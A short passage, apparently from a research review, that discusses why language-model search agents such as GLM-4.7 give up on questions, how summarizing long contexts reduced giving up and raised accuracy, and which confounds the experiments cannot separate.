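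Harder questions would make models both fail more steps and give up more often, so the comparison doesn't prove that the failed steps caused the giving up. Changing the context is more informative. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer in 58 per cent of its searches. Asking it to continue hardly changed this figure. When it replaced its earlier work with a summary each time the context grew long, the figure fell to about 1 per cent and accuracy rose from 34 to 49 per cent.

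Many of the remaining searches ran out of turns, since the share with no answer rose from zero to 42 per cent. The summary shortened the context as well as removing the record of failed attempts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Replacing the failed steps with neutral text of the same length would separate them. Like Dongre and colleagues, Xia and colleagues recorded only what the models wrote and did, so their results don't show how the hidden states changed as the failed attempts accumulated.
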